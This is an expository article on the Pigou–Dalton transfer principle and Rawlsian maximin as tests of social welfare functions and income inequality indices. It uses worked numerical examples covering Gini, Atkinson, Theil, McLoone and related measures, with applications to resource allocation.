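# The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle and Rawlsian maximin as tests of fairness measures in resource allocation and facility location

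## What the two tests require

The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle and Rawlsian maximin are two standards for judging how fairly an allocation treats the people it affects. The transfer principle, from early twentieth-century British economics, holds that moving a benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off person, without loss, improves the allocation or at least does not make it worse. Maximin ranks allocations by how well off the worst-off person is. The American philosopher John Rawls gave priority to the worst-off in his theory of justice. Economists and operations researchers use both standards to examine the formulas planners use to compare health budgets, delivery rounds, shares of network capacity and sites for public facilities.

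### The planner's problem

A planner faces a set of feasible allocations and has to pick one. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, write the task in a general form:

maximise W(u), where u = U(x) and x is feasible.

Here x describes what the planner does, and the utility vector u = (u₁, …, uₙ) lists how well off each of the n people is as a result. A social welfare function W turns this list into one number, where higher is better. One example is medical triage under a budget B. Treating patient i costs cᵢ, and the patient can expect aᵢ quality-adjusted life years without treatment and aᵢ + bᵢ with it. The budget, treatment costs and expected outcomes determine which utility vectors are possible, and the choice of W determines which of those is best. Some planners instead minimise an inequality index, which is higher when the distribution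 is more unequal. Negating the index turns it into a social welfare function.

In *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Hervé Moulin chooses a measure of utility to suit the problem, and it need not be happiness. For a public facility, utility is the negative of the distance from a person's home. For a shared stock of fruit, it is the quantity of vitamins each person gets. An outsider can measure both and compare them between people. Formulas that compare utilities are harder to justify when utility depends on taste, such as a liking for cake, because an outsider can't measure taste as easily.

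Two modest requirements apply to almost every formula in this field. Anonymity, which Moulin calls symmetry, means that only the levels matter and not who holds them, so (7, 2, 8, 2, 4, 4, 2) and (4, 8, 4, 2, 7, 2, 2) are equally good. Monotonicity means that a measure never improves when some people become worse off and nobody becomes better off. The Pareto principle is more demanding, and *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) gives two versions of it. Weak Pareto requires the ranking to improve strictly whenever everybody gains, while strong Pareto requires this whenever at least one person gains and nobody loses.

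Inequality indices generally violate monotonicity. One example is the range, the gap between the highest and lowest utility. If the third person in (10, 10, 12) loses 2 units, the range falls from 2 to 0, which counts as an improvement even though one person has lost and nobody has gained.

Pareto efficiency is almost no help in judging fairness. Moulin points out that when people divide a single good that everyone wants more of, every full division is efficient, including the one that gives everything to one person. Rawls made the same criticism at the level of whole societies, noting that serfdom is efficient if no reform could help the serfs without hurting the landowners. Choosing among efficient outcomes therefore requires a further principle, and the transfer principle and maximin are two candidates.

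### The transfer principle

In *The Economics of Welfare*, which grew out of his *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), Pigou argued from diminishing marginal utility. An extra pound satisfies a more urgent want for a poor person than for a rich one, so moving income from a relatively rich person to a relatively poor person "of similar temperament" must raise total satisfaction, provided that national income does not shrink in the process. Pigou also saw that "less unequal" has no single meaning in a community of more than two people, because different statistical measures can disagree.

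In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, Hugh Dalton (1920) defined inequality as the total welfare that an equal distribution would produce divided by the total that the actual distribution produces. Computing this ratio requires the exact relation between income and welfare, which nobody knows. Dalton therefore set out general principles that could "serve as tests" of any proposed measure. The first was the principle of transfers, for which he cited page 24 of Pigou's 1912 book in a footnote. Under this principle, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality if it is smaller than the difference between their incomes. For incomes of 11 and 5, a transfer of 3 reduces inequality the most because it makes the incomes equal. A transfer of 6 swaps the two incomes, and a larger one widens the gap.

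Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, observe that Pigou and Dalton left several readings open and that theorists since about 1970 have concentrated on one. In the notation of Chen and Hooker, take any two people i and j and any amount ε > 0 such that uᵢ + ε ≤ uⱼ − ε. The amount ε moves from j to i, the total stays fixed, and j does not end up below i. Then:

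- Weak transfer principle: W(after) ≥ W(before).
- Strict transfer principle: W(after) > W(before).

For an inequality index, the signs are reversed. Moulin's version also allows the two people to swap ranks, provided both new levels lie strictly between the old ones, so (5, 11) may become (10, 6). Under anonymity this extension makes no difference, because (10, 6) is as good as (6, 10), which an ordinary transfer of 1 would produce.

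The choice between the weak and the strict form matters more. Chen and Hooker use the weak form, while Dubey and Laguzzi use the strict one. The weak form is easy to pass. Even a useless formula that gives every utility vector the same score passes it, because no transfer makes that score worse.

Pigou and Dalton's original principle concerned transfers of income, while the modern version above concerns transfers of utility. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of income. Incomes of 4 and 16 then give utilities of 2 and 4, for a total of 6. If the richer person gives the poorer one 6 units of income, both have 10, and total utility rises to about 6.32. A utilitarian, who cares only about the sum, therefore supports the income transfer. But a transfer of one unit of utility, from (2, 4) to (3, 3), leaves the sum at 6, so the utilitarian is indifferent. Anyone who prefers (3, 3)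 must object to inequality of well-being itself, which Moulin calls an aversion to "pure" inequality, and diminishing marginal utility gives no support for that objection.

The principle is easy to check for the large family of formulas that add up a score for each person, W(u) = g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), with g increasing. Moulin shows that W passes the weak form exactly when g is concave, meaning that each further unit of utility adds no more to the score than the unit before it. A Pigou–Dalton transfer takes ε of utility from a better-off person and gives it to a worse-off one, so when g is concave the recipient's score rises by at least as much as the donor's falls. If each further unit adds strictly less, as with the square root, the gain always exceeds the loss and the strict form holds. With g(u) = u², each further unit adds more, and a planner who maximised the total score would want to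 give all the utility to one person.

### Maximin, leximin and the difference principle

Maximin sets W(u) = min(u₁, …, uₙ). When the numbers are burdens, such as distances or workloads, the planner minimises the largest of them instead. W satisfies monotonicity and weak Pareto but not strong Pareto. In a change from (2, 10, 10) to (2, 10, 15), one person gains and nobody loses, but the minimum stays at 2.

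Leximin fixes this by breaking ties. It sorts each utility vector from lowest to highest and compares the lowest entries, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, compares (6, 6, 2) with (55, 5, 2). Maximin treats the two as equal. Leximin ranks the first higher because its second-lowest entry is 6 rather than 5, regardless of the 49 units another person forgoes. Chen and Hooker call the same rule leximax. Strictly, it is not a social welfare function, because, as Moulin notes, no formula that produces a single number can reproduce the leximin ranking. In practice, an analyst solves a series of optimisation problems, raising the lowest utility as far as possible, holding it there, and then moving on to the next lowest.

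Rawls's own principle applies more narrowly than this arithmetic. In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition; first published in 1971), Rawls (1999) proposes the difference principle, which holds that the higher expectations of better-placed people are just only if they belong to a scheme that improves the expectations of the least advantaged. For example, an entrepreneur may have better prospects than an unskilled worker only if cutting those prospects would leave the worker even worse off. The principle governs a society's basic structure, meaning its major institutions, and compares typical members of social classes rather than named individuals. It measures their position by primary goods. Shenoy and Martin, in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, give Rawls's list of social primary goods: liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth,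 and later self-respect. Equal basic liberties take priority, and positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

Rawls argues for these principles from the original position, an imagined agreement on the rules of a society. All the parties to it stand in the same situation, and nobody "is able to design principles to favor his particular condition." In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls his criterion of distributive equity and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things." Under the rule for uncertainty, people who do not know their place in society should choose as if the worst place will be theirs. Many readers have taken this rule to be the next step in the argument, and the shared name is one reason Rawls avoided calling his own principle maximin.

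According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later accepted that the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty cannot justify the difference principle by itself. Cautious people could also accept a society that protects basic liberties, guarantees a decent minimum and then maximises average utility. Rawls argued against that alternative mainly on the basis of reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should not gain at the expense of those who have less. Harsanyi (1975) rejected the whole approach in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, but the dispute over extreme cases is separate from the question of what maximin requires.

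Planners who call an objective "Rawlsian" thus use the form of the difference principle without most of the context Rawls gave it. Their use differs most from his in health care. Rawls applied the difference principle only to the shares of people who take part in economic cooperation, and left the care of people with serious disabilities to other principles. A hospital may have good reasons to maximise the lowest expected number of life years, but it cannot justify this simply by citing the difference principle.

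The importance of tie-breaking also depends on the setting. Rawls stated a lexical version of his principle (leximin), citing Amartya Sen's 1970 work, but set it aside because he expected that in a whole society, whenever the better-off stand to gain a great deal, there will be some way to pass part of the gain down. That is plausible for a tax system but much less so for a single clinic. A new site may shorten the journey for twenty households but not for the most remote one, and the planner may have nothing to pass on to that household. Ties in the minimum are common in such problems, so the difference between maximin and leximin matters in practice.

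### A condition and a ranking

The transfer principle is a condition that a formula can pass or fail. Maximin is itself a formula that ranks every pair of allocations, sometimes as equal. The difference shows when three people have utilities (2, 5, 11) and 2 units pass from the third person to the second, giving (2, 7, 9).

| Formula | (2, 5, 11) | (2, 7, 9) | Effect of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
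| Sum | 18 | 18 | none |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | none |
| Leximin | second-lowest is 5 | second-lowest is 7 | improvement |
| Sum of square roots | 6.97 | 7.06 | improvement |
| Sum of squares | 150 | 134 | setback |

One example is enough to show that a formula fails, so the sum of squares fails even the weak form, and the sum and the minimum fail the strict form. Showing that a formula passes takes a general argument. The sum passes the weak form because the total is fixed. The minimum also passes the weak form, because the giver stays at or above the receiver's new level, which is higher than the receiver's old one, so the minimum can never fall. Leximin passes the strict form because the receiver rises from their old level and nobody drops to that level or below it, so the first entry to change in the sorted list goes up.

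The same transfer shows why some theorists find the principle too demanding. It narrows the gap between the second and third person from 6 to 2 but widens the gap between the first and second from 3 to 5. The weaker Chateauneuf–Moyes condition avoids this side effect by using transfers that move equal shares from a whole upper group to a whole lower group.

The transfer principle cannot rank (3, 3, 3) against (2, 10, 10), because their totals are 9 and 22 and transfers leave the total unchanged. Dalton wrote that the principle's scope is "narrowly limited" to some of the cases in which both the total and the number of people stay the same. Maximin and leximin rank (3, 3, 3) higher, since its smallest value is 3 rather than 2. The sum ranks (2, 10, 10) higher, and so does the sum of square roots, by 7.74 to 5.20. Leximin and the sum of square roots therefore rank this pair in opposite orders,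 although both pass the strict transfer principle.

Even when two distributions have the same total, the transfer principle may not rank them. Both (2, 8, 8) and (3, 4, 11) add up to 18. The poorest person has more in the second, but the poorest two together have 10 in the first and only 7 in the second. Transfers can lead from one distribution to another only if the poorest person, the poorest two and so on all end up with at least as much as before. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, connected this relation, called Lorenz dominance, with the principle of transfers. Neither of these two distributions dominates the other, so the principle does not rank them. Adding strong Pareto to the strict transfer principle makes it possible to rank some more pairs. Any formula that satisfies both must rank (2, 7, 12) above (2, 5, 11), because a transfer leads to (2, 7, 9) and the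 third person then gains 3. The two conditions together still do not rank (3, 3, 3) against (2, 10, 10).

The two standards also need different information. To recognise a Pigou–Dalton transfer, a planner must know that one person's gain equals another's loss, which requires a common unit. To apply maximin, the planner needs to know only who is worse off than whom. Rawls saw this as an advantage of his principle, because it is enough to identify the least favoured person and what that person would rationally prefer.

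A theorem in Moulin's chapter connects the transfer principle to leximin. A ranking must be leximin if it respects the transfer principle, satisfies anonymity, improves whenever someone gains and nobody loses, and stays the same when everyone's utility is rescaled in the same way that preserves the order of levels. For example, the strict transfer principle places (2, 7, 9) above (2, 5, 11). Rescaling utility so that 11 becomes 111 and values up to 9 are unchanged preserves the order of levels, so (2, 7, 9) must also rank above (2, 5, 111). The transfer principle by itself applies only to even exchanges, but together with the rescaling condition it favors one person losing 102 units so that another can gain 2. Anyone who accepts the transfer principle but rejects that result must hold that the sizes of gains and losses are meaningful.

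### Maximin as an objective and as a test

A planner can use maximin as the objective to optimise, and an analyst can use it to test whether another measure gives priority to the worst-off. This test needs a definition of priority, because hardly any other measure agrees with maximin on every pair of allocations.

Dubey and Laguzzi, who study how to rank infinite sequences of generations, set out a pass-or-fail version that also works for a finite list of people. Suppose two allocations differ for only two people, one of whom is worse off than the other in both. Hammond Equity requires the allocation that is better for the worse-off person to rank at least as high, and Strong Equity requires it to rank strictly higher. The other person may lose any amount, as long as they remain ahead. If the total also stays fixed, the change is a Pigou–Dalton transfer, so the transfer principle applies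 to a small part of the cases that these conditions cover.

The allocations (2, 7, 9) and (2, 5, 111) show how the formulas differ. Leximin ranks the first higher, as Strong Equity requires. The minimum is 2 in both, so maximin ranks them equally, which satisfies Hammond Equity but not Strong Equity. The sum of square roots satisfies the strict transfer principle but fails Hammond Equity, because it is 14.19 for the second allocation and only 7.06 for the first. It still gives some priority to people with less. At utilities of 2 and 10, a small gain to the lower person outweighs a loss to the higher person up to about 2.2 times as large. The corresponding ratio is 1 for the plain sum and has no upper limit for the minimum. For many practical purposes, this ratio is more informative than whether a formula passes or fails a test.

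Analysts sometimes use a looser check, asking only whether a measure leads to the same allocation as maximin in the problem at hand. This can mislead, because a measure that agrees with maximin in one problem may disagree in another. A planner who minimises the range will choose (3, 3, 3) over (2, 10, 10), as maximin would, but will also choose (1, 1, 1) over (2, 10, 10), which leaves everyone worse off, including the worst-off person.

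## Income inequality indices under the transfer test

The transfer principle began as a way to choose among statistics. By 1920 statisticians had devised several measures of spread for data of any kind, and Dalton used the principle to test which suited incomes.

### Dalton's verdicts

The mean deviation, the average distance of incomes from the mean, did badly because it responds only to transfers that cross the mean. It falls when a tax on large incomes pays for old-age pensions, but it does not change when a tax on incomes just below the mean pays for those pensions, or when a tax on people just above the mean buys "additional comforts for millionaires". The standard deviation falls whenever a transfer narrows the gap between two incomes. So does the Italian statistician Corrado Gini's mean difference, which averages the gaps between all pairs of incomes. Dividing the mean difference by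 twice the mean gives the Gini coefficient. Dalton could not test Vilfredo Pareto's measure, because Pareto's supposed law of incomes allows only one distribution for a given total income and number of people, so no transfer is possible under it.

Dalton ranked Arthur Bowley's measure third, (Q₃ − Q₁)/(Q₃ + Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the incomes a quarter and three quarters of the way up the distribution. He put it above the mean deviation, which came last, because more transfers change it, but he did not consider the direction of the change. For example, the incomes (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9) have quartiles of 2 and 6 and a Bowley measure of 0.5. If the richest person gives 1 to the next richest, the upper quartile rises to 7 and the measure rises to 0.56, even though the transfer is equalizing. The mean deviation never rises after an equalizing transfer, so it passes the weak form of the transfer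 test, which Bowley's measure fails. By the modern distinction between weak and strict forms, Dalton should therefore have ranked the mean deviation above Bowley's measure.

Dalton also proposed tests for cases where total income changes. One requires inequality to fall when all incomes rise in the same proportion. This followed from his definition of inequality as a loss of potential welfare, under the welfare functions he tried, but none of the seven measures he compared had this property. Most later theorists held instead that inequality should stay the same when all incomes double, and built this into their indices by dividing by the mean.

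### The formulas and one worked transfer

The table shows the common indices for incomes of (2, 4, 6, 12), before and after the third person gives 1 to the second. In the formulas, n is the number of people, μ the mean, m the median, g the geometric mean, ln the natural logarithm and abs the absolute value. A higher number means more inequality, except for the McLoone index, where it means less.

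| Index | Formula | (2, 4, 6, 12) | (2, 5, 5, 12) | Transfer principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | highest − lowest | 10 | 10 | weak only |
| Mean deviation | (1/n) Σ abs(xᵢ − μ) | 3 | 3 | weak only |
| Hoover | Σ abs(xᵢ − μ) / (2nμ) | 0.25 | 0.25 | weak only |
| Variance | (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² | 14 | 13.5 | strict |
| Coefficient of variation | √variance / μ | 0.624 | 0.612 | strict |
| Gini | Σᵢ Σⱼ abs(xᵢ − xⱼ) / (2n²μ) | 0.333 | 0.3125 | strict |
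| Theil | (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ) ln(xᵢ/μ) | 0.187 | 0.179 | strict |
| Mean log deviation | (1/n) Σ ln(μ/xᵢ) | 0.203 | 0.193 | strict |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 1 − [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / μ | 0.333 | 0.322 | strict |
| McLoone | average of incomes at or below m, divided by m | 0.6 | 0.8 | fails |
| Variance of logarithms | (1/n) Σ (ln xᵢ − ln g)² | 0.422 | 0.401 | fails |

The last column shows whether each index passes the test for all transfers between people with positive incomes. The McLoone index and the variance of logarithms both improve in this example but fail in others.

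The range does not change here because the transfer involves neither the richest person nor the poorest. The Hoover index is the share of total income that would have to be transferred to make all incomes equal. In both distributions the person with 12 would have to give up 6 of the 24 units, so the index stays at 0.25. Chen and Hooker list the relative range, the relative mean deviation and the Hoover index as satisfying the Pigou–Dalton condition, which is correct for the weak form they use. Dalton's "bad measure" and their "yes" therefore describe the same behaviour of the mean deviation. A planner who minimises the Hoover index will never make a distribution worse under the transfer principle, but has no reason to transfer income from someone just below the mean to a destitute person.

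The Gini coefficient always falls under a Pigou–Dalton transfer. Moving δ from a richer person to someone r ranks poorer, without changing the order, lowers it by 2rδ/(n²μ), which here is 2/(16 × 6), or about 0.021. The two people's incomes affect this amount only through their ranks, so a pound transferred between neighbours in the ranking has the same effect whether they are poor or rich. Location planners apply the same formula to people's distances from a facility.

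*Unifying the Hoover and Gini indices* (2026) presents a family of indices that lie between Hoover and Gini. If X₁ and X₂ are the incomes of two people drawn at random, the index is the average of abs((X₁ − μ) − λ(X₂ − μ)) divided by 2μ. Setting λ = 0 gives Hoover and λ = 1 gives Gini. At λ = 0.5 the worked transfer lowers the index from 0.281 to 0.271. No member of the family rises under a Pigou–Dalton transfer, but below λ = 1 some transfers have no effect. For example, moving from (1, 1, 10, 12) to (1, 1, 11, 11) leaves the index with λ = 0.5 unchanged. The indices between Hoover and Gini therefore keep some of Hoover's insensitivity to transfers among the rich.

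### Two measures that fail the weak form

The McLoone index compares incomes in the lower half with the median and ignores how far the rich are above it. Chen and Hooker show that it violates the transfer principle. In (0.5, 1, 3), the median is 1 and the two people at or below it average 0.75, so the index is 0.75. If the richest person gives 0.5 to the middle one, the distribution becomes (0.5, 1.5, 2.5). The two lower incomes now average 1, but the index drops to 0.667 because the transfer also raises the median to 1.5, and the poorest person's unchanged income is compared with that higher median.

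The McLoone index does satisfy the Chateauneuf–Moyes condition, under which givers and receivers must be whole groups at the top and bottom. If the richest person splits the 0.5 equally between the other two, the incomes become (0.75, 1.25, 2.5) and the index rises to 0.8. Someone who wants the poor to keep pace with the middle class might reasonably prefer this behaviour. But the index measures the position of the poor relative to the middle, so it is a mistake to report it as a measure of overall inequality.

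The variance of logarithms has a less visible defect. Economists have found it convenient because multiplying all incomes by the same number adds a constant to every logarithm, which leaves the variance unchanged. To see what a small transfer does, differentiate the formula with respect to one income:

∂V/∂xᵢ = (2/n) × (ln xᵢ − ln g) / xᵢ.

A transfer from a richer to a poorer person reduces V only if this quantity is larger for the giver than for the receiver. It rises with income up to e × g, about 2.7 times the geometric mean, and then falls. If both people are above that point, a transfer from the richer to the less rich increases the index. This happens because the logarithm compresses high incomes, so the giver's logarithm falls by less than the receiver's rises, and both are already far above the average.

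An exercise in the textbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* compares (1, 1, 1, 1, 41) with (1, 1, 1, 21, 21), where the richest person has given 20 to one of the others. The variance of logarithms rises from 2.206 to 2.225. The first 4 units of the transfer produce (1, 1, 1, 5, 37) and lower the index to 2.036. The other 16 units pass between two people who both already have more than the remaining three, and they raise the index above its starting value. The mean log deviation, which also uses logarithms, falls from 1.45 to 0.98 over the whole transfer. Its formula sums a convex function of each income, while the variance of logarithms squares the logarithms, and the squared logarithm is not convex at high incomes.

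### Transfers, Lorenz curves and majorization

Checking transfers one at a time would be hopeless for a population of millions. A theorem of the mathematicians Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, from 1929 and their 1934 book *Inequalities*, replaces the search with a simple comparison. For two lists x and y with the same total and the same number of people, these statements are equivalent:

- A finite series of Pigou–Dalton transfers, with people swapping places where necessary, leads from y to x.
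- For every k, the poorest k people together have at least as much in x as in y.
- The sum of g(xᵢ) is at least the sum of g(yᵢ) for every concave function g.

The condition on the poorest k people is Lorenz dominance. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive, and one distribution dominates another when its curve is nowhere lower. When x dominates y, mathematicians say that y majorizes x, meaning that y is at least as spread out. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) use Lorenz dominance to define a more equitable allocation of protective resources, and justify the definition by its equivalence with transfers.

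More surprisingly, if a target distribution dominates the starting one, a sequence of transfers from richer to poorer people can always reach it. For example, (4, 5, 7, 8) dominates (2, 4, 6, 12) because its running totals of 4, 9, 16 and 24 are never below the starting totals of 2, 6, 12 and 24. Each transfer goes from a person above their target to a poorer person below theirs, with everyone between them already on target, and equals the smaller of the excess and the shortfall. Here the fourth person gives 1 to the third, then 1 to the second, then 2 to the first. Dominance guarantees that a suitable pair exists until the target is reached, and each transfer brings at least one person exactly to their target, so n people never need more than n − 1 transfers.

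A social welfare function is Schur-concave if, given two income lists with the same total and number of people, it never ranks the more spread-out one higher. The Schur-concave functions are exactly those that respect the transfer principle (Gajdos 2004). For inequality indices, where higher is worse, the matching property is Schur-convexity. Schur-concavity is broader than requiring a concave score for each person, which works only for formulas that add up separate individual scores. It also covers the minimum, which depends on only one person's income, and the Gini coefficient with its sign reversed, which compares people with each other.

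Atkinson's 1970 paper applied this mathematics to Dalton's original difficulty, that nobody knows how income turns into welfare. Researchers on risk had already worked out when every risk-averse person prefers one lottery to another with the same average prize, and Atkinson saw that ranking income distributions is formally the same problem. If one distribution Lorenz-dominates another with the same mean, total welfare is at least as high in the first for every increasing concave relation between income and welfare, so the ranking does not depend on the exact relation. If the Lorenz curves cross, one can always find two such relations that give opposite rankings. In a tribute written after Atkinson's death, Aaberge and sixteen co-authors (2017) credit the paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality, and add that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently put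 forward similar ideas.

### Atkinson's index and the approach to maximin

When Lorenz curves cross, ranking the distributions requires a judgement about how much priority poorer people should have. Dalton's ratio is an imperfect way to express that judgement because its value depends on where the welfare scale starts. With logarithmic welfare, the ratio for (2, 4, 6, 12) is ln 6 / ln 4.90, or 1.13. Adding 10 to everyone's welfare score lowers the ratio to 1.02, although it changes no comparison between distributions of the same population.

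Atkinson avoided this by measuring the loss in income. According to *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), the approach's strength is that it starts from the explicit value judgements of a hypothetical independent judge. The judge scores an income x as x^(1−ε)/(1 − ε), or as ln x when ε = 1, and adds up the scores. The parameter ε, inequality aversion, sets how quickly extra income loses value. The "equally distributed equivalent" income is the amount that would produce the same total if everyone had it. The index is the proportion by which this amount falls below the mean.

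With ε = 2, each income x has a score of −1/x. The scores for (2, 4, 6, 12) add up to −1, and so do four scores of −1/4, so the equally distributed equivalent is 4. The mean is 6, which makes the index 1 − 4/6, or 0.333. Under this choice of ε, society could lose a third of its income and be just as well off if it divided the rest equally. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* shows how to derive several other indices by comparing averages in a similar way. At ε = 1, the equivalent income is the geometric mean, and the mean log deviation is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean. Half the squared coefficient of variation comes from an average that gives more weight to high incomes.

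A small gain to one person balances a loss 2^ε times as large to someone with twice the income. The loss is twice the gain at ε = 1, four times at ε = 2 and 1,024 times at ε = 10. Network engineers call the same sums alpha-fairness. As ε grows without limit, the equally distributed equivalent approaches the lowest income, and the judge's ranking approaches maximin. The next table shows this for (2, 8, 8) and (3, 4, 11), the pair that the transfer principle cannot rank because their Lorenz curves cross.

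| Inequality aversion ε | Equivalent income, (2, 8, 8) | Equivalent income, (3, 4, 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.56 | 5.52 |
| 1 | 5.04 | 5.09 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 3.36 |
| limit | 2 | 3 |

For ε above 1, the equivalent income lies between the lowest income and n^(1/(ε−1)) times the lowest income. At ε = 10, this multiple is 1.13 for three people and about 4.6 for a million, so in a large society the equivalent income may be noticeably above the lowest income even when ε seems extreme. Equivalent income satisfies the strict transfer principle for every positive ε, but as ε tends to infinity it becomes maximin, which satisfies only the weak principle.

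The equivalent income approaches maximin, but the index approaches 1 − (lowest income)/μ, which is zero whenever all incomes are equal, however low they are. A planner who wants to help the worst-off should therefore maximise the equivalent income rather than minimise the index, which, like the range, violates monotonicity.

### When two passing indices disagree

The Gini coefficient and Atkinson's index with ε = 2 both pass the strict form of the transfer test, but they rank the two distributions in the table differently. The Gini coefficient is 0.222 for (2, 8, 8) and 0.296 for (3, 4, 11), so the first is more equal on Gini, but it is less equal on Atkinson's index. The transfer principle gives no reason to trust one index over the other.

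One possible remedy is to give more weight to transfers among poorer people. In *Transfer Sensitive Inequality Measures* (1987), Anthony Shorrocks and James Foster combined a transfer that reduces inequality among poorer people with one that increases it among richer people, sized to keep the variance unchanged. An index is transfer-sensitive if it satisfies the transfer principle and always falls under such a combination.

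If three people have incomes of (1, 5, 6) and the second gives 1 to the first, the distribution becomes (2, 4, 6). If the second then gives 1 to the third, it becomes (2, 3, 7). The total is 12 throughout, and the initial and final distributions have the same variance. Their Lorenz curves cross, so Lorenz dominance does not rank them. They also have the same coefficient of variation and the same Gini coefficient, 0.278. But the Theil index falls from 0.180 to 0.139, and Atkinson's index with ε = 1 falls from 0.223 to 0.131. These two indices are transfer-sensitive, unlike the coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient.

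Shorrocks and Foster show that, when two Lorenz curves cross once, all transfer-sensitive indices agree that the distribution with the higher curve at the bottom is less unequal exactly when its coefficient of variation is no greater than the other's. By this rule, (2, 3, 7) is less unequal than (1, 5, 6). The rule does not rank (3, 4, 11) against (2, 8, 8), because the first has the better-off bottom person but also the larger variance, 12.7 against 8. This is consistent with the table, where Atkinson's index reverses its ranking of the two between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. *More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson 2008), written in 1973, had already applied the same mathematics, third-order stochastic dominance, to crossing curves. The extra condition extends the ranking, but it requires a further value judgement that someone can accept the transfer principle without sharing.

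### Prioritarian and egalitarian readings

Two different moral views lead to the transfer principle when it is applied to well-being. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, so they add up a concave function of each person's well-being. Egalitarians object to the gaps between people. An even transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person benefits the one whose gains matter more to prioritarians and narrows the gap that egalitarians object to, so both views can endorse it.

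The welfare measure based on the Gini coefficient and the sum of square roots differ in whether an unaffected person's utility can change which of two allocations is better. The Gini-based measure is μ(1 − G), where μ is mean utility and G is the Gini coefficient. It is a weighted sum of the ranked utilities, and for three people the weights are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1, with the largest for the worst-off. Suppose two of the three could have utilities of either (4, 10) or (5, 8). If the third person has 1, the weighted sums are 27 and 28, so (5, 8) is better. If the third has 20, they are 70 and 69, so (4, 10) is better. The third person's utility is the same under both options, but it affects the ranks of the other two and therefore their weights. The sum of square roots is higher for (4, 10) whatever the third person has, because the first two people contribute 5.16 rather than 5.06.

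The transfer principle does not settle which of these is right, because that depends on the nature of fairness. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (2026) tries to give the Gini side a firmer basis, arguing that the intuitive appeal of Lorenz curves and Gini coefficients does not amount to an axiomatic justification. It takes convex curves as the objects to be ranked, adds an egalitarian premise to structural axioms from decision theory, and derives a generalised Gini formula that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. This moves the disagreement to the axioms, since a prioritarian can accept the mathematics but reject any axiom that makes one person's weight depend on another's position.

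The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends the transfer principle for well-being in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). On Adler's account, each person has a claim in favour of whichever outcome is better for them. A claim is stronger when more well-being is at stake and when the claimant is worse off. A Pigou–Dalton transfer gives claims to only two people, with equal amounts of well-being at stake. The worse-off person's claim favours the transfer and is stronger than the other person's claim against it. In the move from (2, 5, 11) to (2, 7, 9), the person at 2 neither gains nor loses and so has no claim, whereas an egalitarian may count the wider gap between that person and the next as a reason against the transfer.

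Adler's argument seems persuasive for well-being, but it does not automatically carry over to income. A seriously ill person may have more money than a healthy neighbour and still be worse off, so an even transfer of income to the neighbour would go from the worse-off person to the better-off one. The argument is also not evidence that ordinary people see income inequality in this way, and Amiel and Cowell give reason to doubt that they do.

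Even when the transfer principle is applied to the right quantity, there can be reasons against equalizing it. Blanchet and colleagues consider three buildings in an earthquake zone, with enough protection for survival chances that add up to 2. Under (1, 1, 0), exactly one building collapses. Under (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), the expected number is still one, but the planner may lose none or all three, depending on how the failures are linked. They prove that, in this model, making the chances more equal is equivalent to making the total loss more ambiguous. A planner who fears a catastrophe therefore has a reason to resist the more equal allocation, but the transfer principle omits this reason because it depends only on how the chances are spread.

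### Indices that give up the principle

Some economists have deliberately weakened the principle to gain another property. In *Inequality Measurement and the Rich*, Cowell and Flachaire (2018) want inequality to rise whenever one person's income moves further from a reference point such as the mean. They call this "monotonicity in distance", which is different from monotonicity of welfare. If the fifth income in (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10) rises from 5 to 7, it moves further from the mean of 4.86, yet the Gini coefficient falls from 0.361 to 0.357 and the Theil index from 0.216 to 0.214. Both fall because the mean in the denominator grows faster than the total of the gaps.

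Dividing by the median instead fixes this for a large class of indices when the distribution has the long upper tail typical of incomes, but it breaks the transfer principle. If the person with 3 in (1, 2, 3, 5, 10) gives half a unit to the person with 2, the median drops from 3 to 2.5, and a Gini coefficient with the median in place of the mean rises from 0.560 to 0.656. Bowley's measure and the McLoone index have the same fault, because their benchmarks also move with one person's income.

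Cowell and Flachaire find that only two kinds of measure satisfy both principles: the absolute Gini, which does not divide by the mean, and the mean log deviation. They recommend the mean log deviation in practice and conclude that the Gini coefficient has understated the rise in inequality in the United States. The mean log deviation also satisfies the strict transfer principle, so an analyst who shares their worry about the rich getting richer can use it without giving up that principle.

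*Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature* (Hippeläinen, 2026) proposes an index based on how sharply the Lorenz curve bends. A sharp bend marks an income range with few people in it, and so a possible boundary between classes. The index averages the curvature κ over the population as (∫ κᵖ dx)^(1/p), and the parameter α = p − 1 expresses aversion to stratification. At α = 0 the index reduces to b/√(1 + b²) − a/√(1 + a²), where b is the highest income divided by the mean and a is the lowest divided by the mean. Like the range, it then depends only on the highest and lowest incomes relative to the mean, so it passes the transfer test only in the weak form.

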